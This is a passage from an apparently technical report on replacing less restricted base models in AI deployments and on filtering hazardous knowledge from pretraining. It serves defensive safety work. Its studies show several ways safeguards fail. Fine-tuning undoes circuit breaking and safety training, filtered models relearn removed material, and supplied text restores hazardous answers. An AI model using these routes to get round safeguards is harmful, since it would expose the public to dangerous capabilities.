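| Student, λ = 0.5 | 38.3% | 28.8% | 83.7% | 17% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.5% | 30.4% | 85.2% | 34% |
| Student, λ = 1.5 | 41.3% | 30.8% | 85.2% | 37% |
| Student, λ = 2 | 37.5% | 28.3% | 85.0% | 42% |
| Student, λ = 10 | 29.6% | 25.0% | 81.6% | 51% |

Replies became steadily shorter as λ rose, so the students learned different strengths. The student at λ = 1.5 did at least as well as DeepScaleR with fewer tokens, though its lead on AIME 2024 was only about one problem in 30. Repeating the process with a student in place of the aligned model eventually lowered accuracy, which had fallen to 14.6% on AIME 2024 after two repetitions.

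The 200 steps took little compute compared with the 3,800 hours on A100 chips used to train DeepScaleR, but someone has to train the aligned model first.

The experiment doesn't show whether refusals carry over, because the training examples were all mathematics. A student that starts as the reference model has to learn its refusals from the training text, so an operator would need to include harmful requests in that text.

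A student model that perfectly imitates the blend also reproduces its faults. In the earlier worked example, the even blend complied with a harmful request 8.7% of the time. A student that starts by complying 90% of the time has a loss of 1.88 on the first token, and the loss falls to zero when its compliance rate reaches 8.7%. A student that almost always refused would have a loss of about 0.09, so training would push it back towards complying more often. The operator should therefore check that the blend is safe before training a model to imitate it, or add refusal training afterwards.

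### Retraining and merging

The operator can instead retrain at the penalty that matches the best λ, as Liu and colleagues recommend. If the original penalty β was 0.1 and the best blend had λ = 0.5, the new penalty is β/λ, or 0.2. Retraining takes more compute than imitation, but it optimises the real reward instead of copying a token-by-token approximation.

Retraining can still be worthwhile for a busy service. If it took 3,800 chip-hours, as DeepScaleR's training did, a live blend would use the same amount of computing in 158 days if it kept one additional chip busy, or in 16 days if it kept ten busy.

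The operator can add a safety adapter's matrices to the base weights, test the merged model, and delete the separate base model and adapter from the server. Requests can then no longer select the base model by name, and a missing adapter file or an adapter scale of zero can no longer expose it. However, the operator loses the space saved by sharing one base model. In the GPT-3 example, each merged version would take up 350 gigabytes instead of 35 megabytes.

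The added layer in *Flexible Realignment* can't merge into the existing matrices in this way. But an operator who has settled on λ = 1 can remove the route that skips the layer, which also ends the doubled memory use.

Developers who train their own models can combine the two sources of behaviour in one model before release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training one teacher model for capability and another, starting from the developers' own pretrained checkpoint, for safety. The team then merged both into a single student model through *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes replies and is trained to match the teachers' token probabilities on them.

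### What a single model gives up

A merged or retrained model has one strength of alignment. If customers need three strengths, the operator can offer three models. This takes more storage, but the operator can test every model it sells, whereas a continuously adjustable strength has too many settings to test them all.

Updates also become slower. An operator can replace a small adapter or steering model quickly, but must send 140 gigabytes to every server to replace a merged 70-billion-parameter model. Merging is simple arithmetic, so most of the delay should come from safety testing, which an updated adapter also needs. A guard can cover an urgent gap in the meantime.

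Variety is the hardest benefit to keep, because the imitation loss puts a fairly small penalty on losing it. If a blend gives ten answers equally often and the student gives only five of them, the loss is 0.69, but it becomes infinite if the student gives any answer that the blend never gives. An operator could instead sample replies from a base model and an aligned model taking turns, screen out the harmful ones, and fine-tune the aligned model on the rest. That might preserve some of the variety, but the operator would have to measure how much.

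### What stays in the weights

Removing the base model cuts off access to it in the running system but does not erase the knowledge it learned. The comparison of Llama 3.1's base and aligned versions showed that alignment training hardly changes where a model stores facts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, relays the argument that safety training is often a "wrapper" over abilities that remain. Earlier work reviewed in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that people who hold the weights can undo existing safeguards with several hundred steps of further training or fewer.

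Removing the base model is still worthwhile because most attackers can only send requests. If they can't reach it, they have to get past the aligned model's refusals.

### Filtering hazardous knowledge out of pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model trained without documents about a dangerous subject stays ignorant of it. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The stricter filter removed the roughly 8% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on hazardous biology. A gentler version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

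The team measured hazardous knowledge using questions about relatively harmless biology as a proxy for knowledge about weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to score each answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtering didn't measurably reduce their general ability outside biology.

The filtered models also resisted retraining. When trained for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, they resisted relearning the filtered material more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal activity on a chosen subject. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps takes little compute. They think good training data may be the greater obstacle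 for an attacker, since the research dataset they used and its tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in its prompt. On 1,000 further questions, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. A web search tool could also supply such text. Circuit breaking blocked the models from using the supplied text, but no defence in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

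Removing whole documents from the training data discards harmless text when only a few sentences are hazardous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) hid individual tokens instead. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little ability in biology, but none in more distant subjects.

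Filtering a subject out of a model's training data can make it easier to teach the model to refuse questions about that subject. Rathi and Radford trained one model on data in which a placeholder replaced medical tokens. After refusal training, it refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

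Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how much medical text their 1-billion-parameter models needed before they could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model:

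| Method | Medical text needed | Added loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 0.59 |

Suppression raised the token requirement about twentyfold, compared with threefold in the smallest model tested, so the method may work better in larger models. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and every model eventually caught up.

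These figures are not directly comparable with the far more reassuring 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies used different models and subjects and measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, long before it can answer questions about specific facts. *Deep Ignorance* is therefore the better guide to whether an attacker can recover facts, but it covers only one subject and models much smaller than today's best.

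Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tries to limit the damage by assigning a hazardous subject its own set of parameters during training that the developer can remove afterwards. Unlabelled hazardous text still had most of its effect on those parameters. This is the reverse of a safety adapter, because removing the separate part makes the model less dangerous.

A capable model may also infer what its training text left out. *Beyond Safe Data* built an artificial medical world in which models produced unsafe outputs even though all their pretraining text was safe. The paper proposes inserting passages that reflect on safety throughout the pretraining text.

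### Training on safer text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering training data seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can be toxic or try to help with a crime without any specialised knowledge.

Developers can make a base model's behaviour safer by adding or rewriting pretraining text. *Safety Pretraining* trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SafeLM on data that included harmful web pages rewritten with context, refusals of harmful requests and articles on ethics. The attack success rate fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. The team reports no loss on standard benchmarks, though the model refused somewhat more harmless requests.

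SafeLM's general ability looked weaker in later tests. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave it further safety training, after which it averaged only 27.4% on tests of knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. They then used SafeLM to teach an ordinary model of the same size, through on-policy distillation on safety prompts. This student model averaged 48.2% on the same tests. Fine-tuning the student on mathematics raised its attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for a model that had received only the usual safety training.

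The method also improved Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, even though they divide text into different tokens. It could therefore replace proxy tuning in some systems. The small safe model would be used to train the large one before release instead of steering it at runtime. The large model may still fail on requests that the small one handles incorrectly.

Pretraining text can also affect how a model behaves when nobody asks for anything harmful. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to the training text of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 45% to 9%. The effect weakened after post-training but didn't disappear.

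All these methods require access to pretraining or substantial further training. A company that downloads a finished base model can't filter its training text, but can choose a model whose developer did.

### When is a less restricted version worth keeping?

The best reason is to give testers a version whose refusals don't hide what the model can do at its most dangerous.

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to give evaluation teams this kind of access to models that could cause large-scale harm, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks. The access must be adequate and include, "as appropriate", logits, internal activity and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version, "if it exists". The same terms apply to independent outside evaluators, whom a company must use unless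 the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find anyone qualified.

Under the Code, companies should give outside evaluators free access to the least restricted version of a model after its release, with the same exception for similarly safe models. A company may therefore have to keep that version available long after launch. But the Code doesn't require the company to host it alongside the public service. Evaluators can use a separate interface, the company's own hardware or a machine at a secure site.

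The Code also calls for companies to keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, and to check at least every six months which people and programs have access. The register also helps with removal, because an operator could otherwise miss a copy.

When defenders and attackers send similar requests, vetted defensive work is a good reason to give trusted users a less restricted version of the model that follows instructions well. It seldom justifies access to a raw base model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest instead filtering dual-use knowledge out of the model and connecting a database of it only for trusted users. The operator could then withdraw the database without changing the model, but would need to protect it as carefully as a less restricted version.

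Researchers need base models to study how training changes behaviour, and developers need them to train replacements. Both can usually work from stored weights on an isolated machine that they shut down afterwards.

### Choosing a replacement

The table applies to operators who control the model's weights. A company that rents a large model through a provider's interface can't merge or retrain it unless the provider offers that service, so its simplest option is to use the provider's aligned model instead.

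| Design | Can the base model go? | Best substitute | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend with a fixed λ | Yes | Retrain at the matching penalty, or train one model to imitate the blend | An imitation copies the blend's harmful answers |
| Blend with an adjustable λ | Yes, if a few settings are enough | One tested model for each setting | Users may gain access to the weakest setting |
| Large base model steered by a small one | Yes | An aligned version of the large model, or safety training from a small teacher | A small teacher passes on its blind spots |
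| Base and aligned models taking turns | Only with some loss of variety | An aligned model fine-tuned on screened replies from the pair | Screening misses some harmful replies |
| Base model as a draft model | Yes | A small aligned draft model with an exact check | The target model's own failures remain |
| Safety adapter on a base model | Yes | Merge the adapter before release | Anyone with the merged weights and the adapter file can undo the merge |
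| Many task adapters on one base model | Yes, after retraining the adapters | Put an aligned model underneath | An adapter may weaken refusals |
| Guard in front of a less restricted model | Yes, for public users | A fully aligned model for the public and a separate service for vetted users | Stolen credentials still reach the vetted service |
| Version kept for testing or research | No, but it can stay offline between uses | Isolated machines that run only during approved work | A tester's mistake or a faulty network can expose it |
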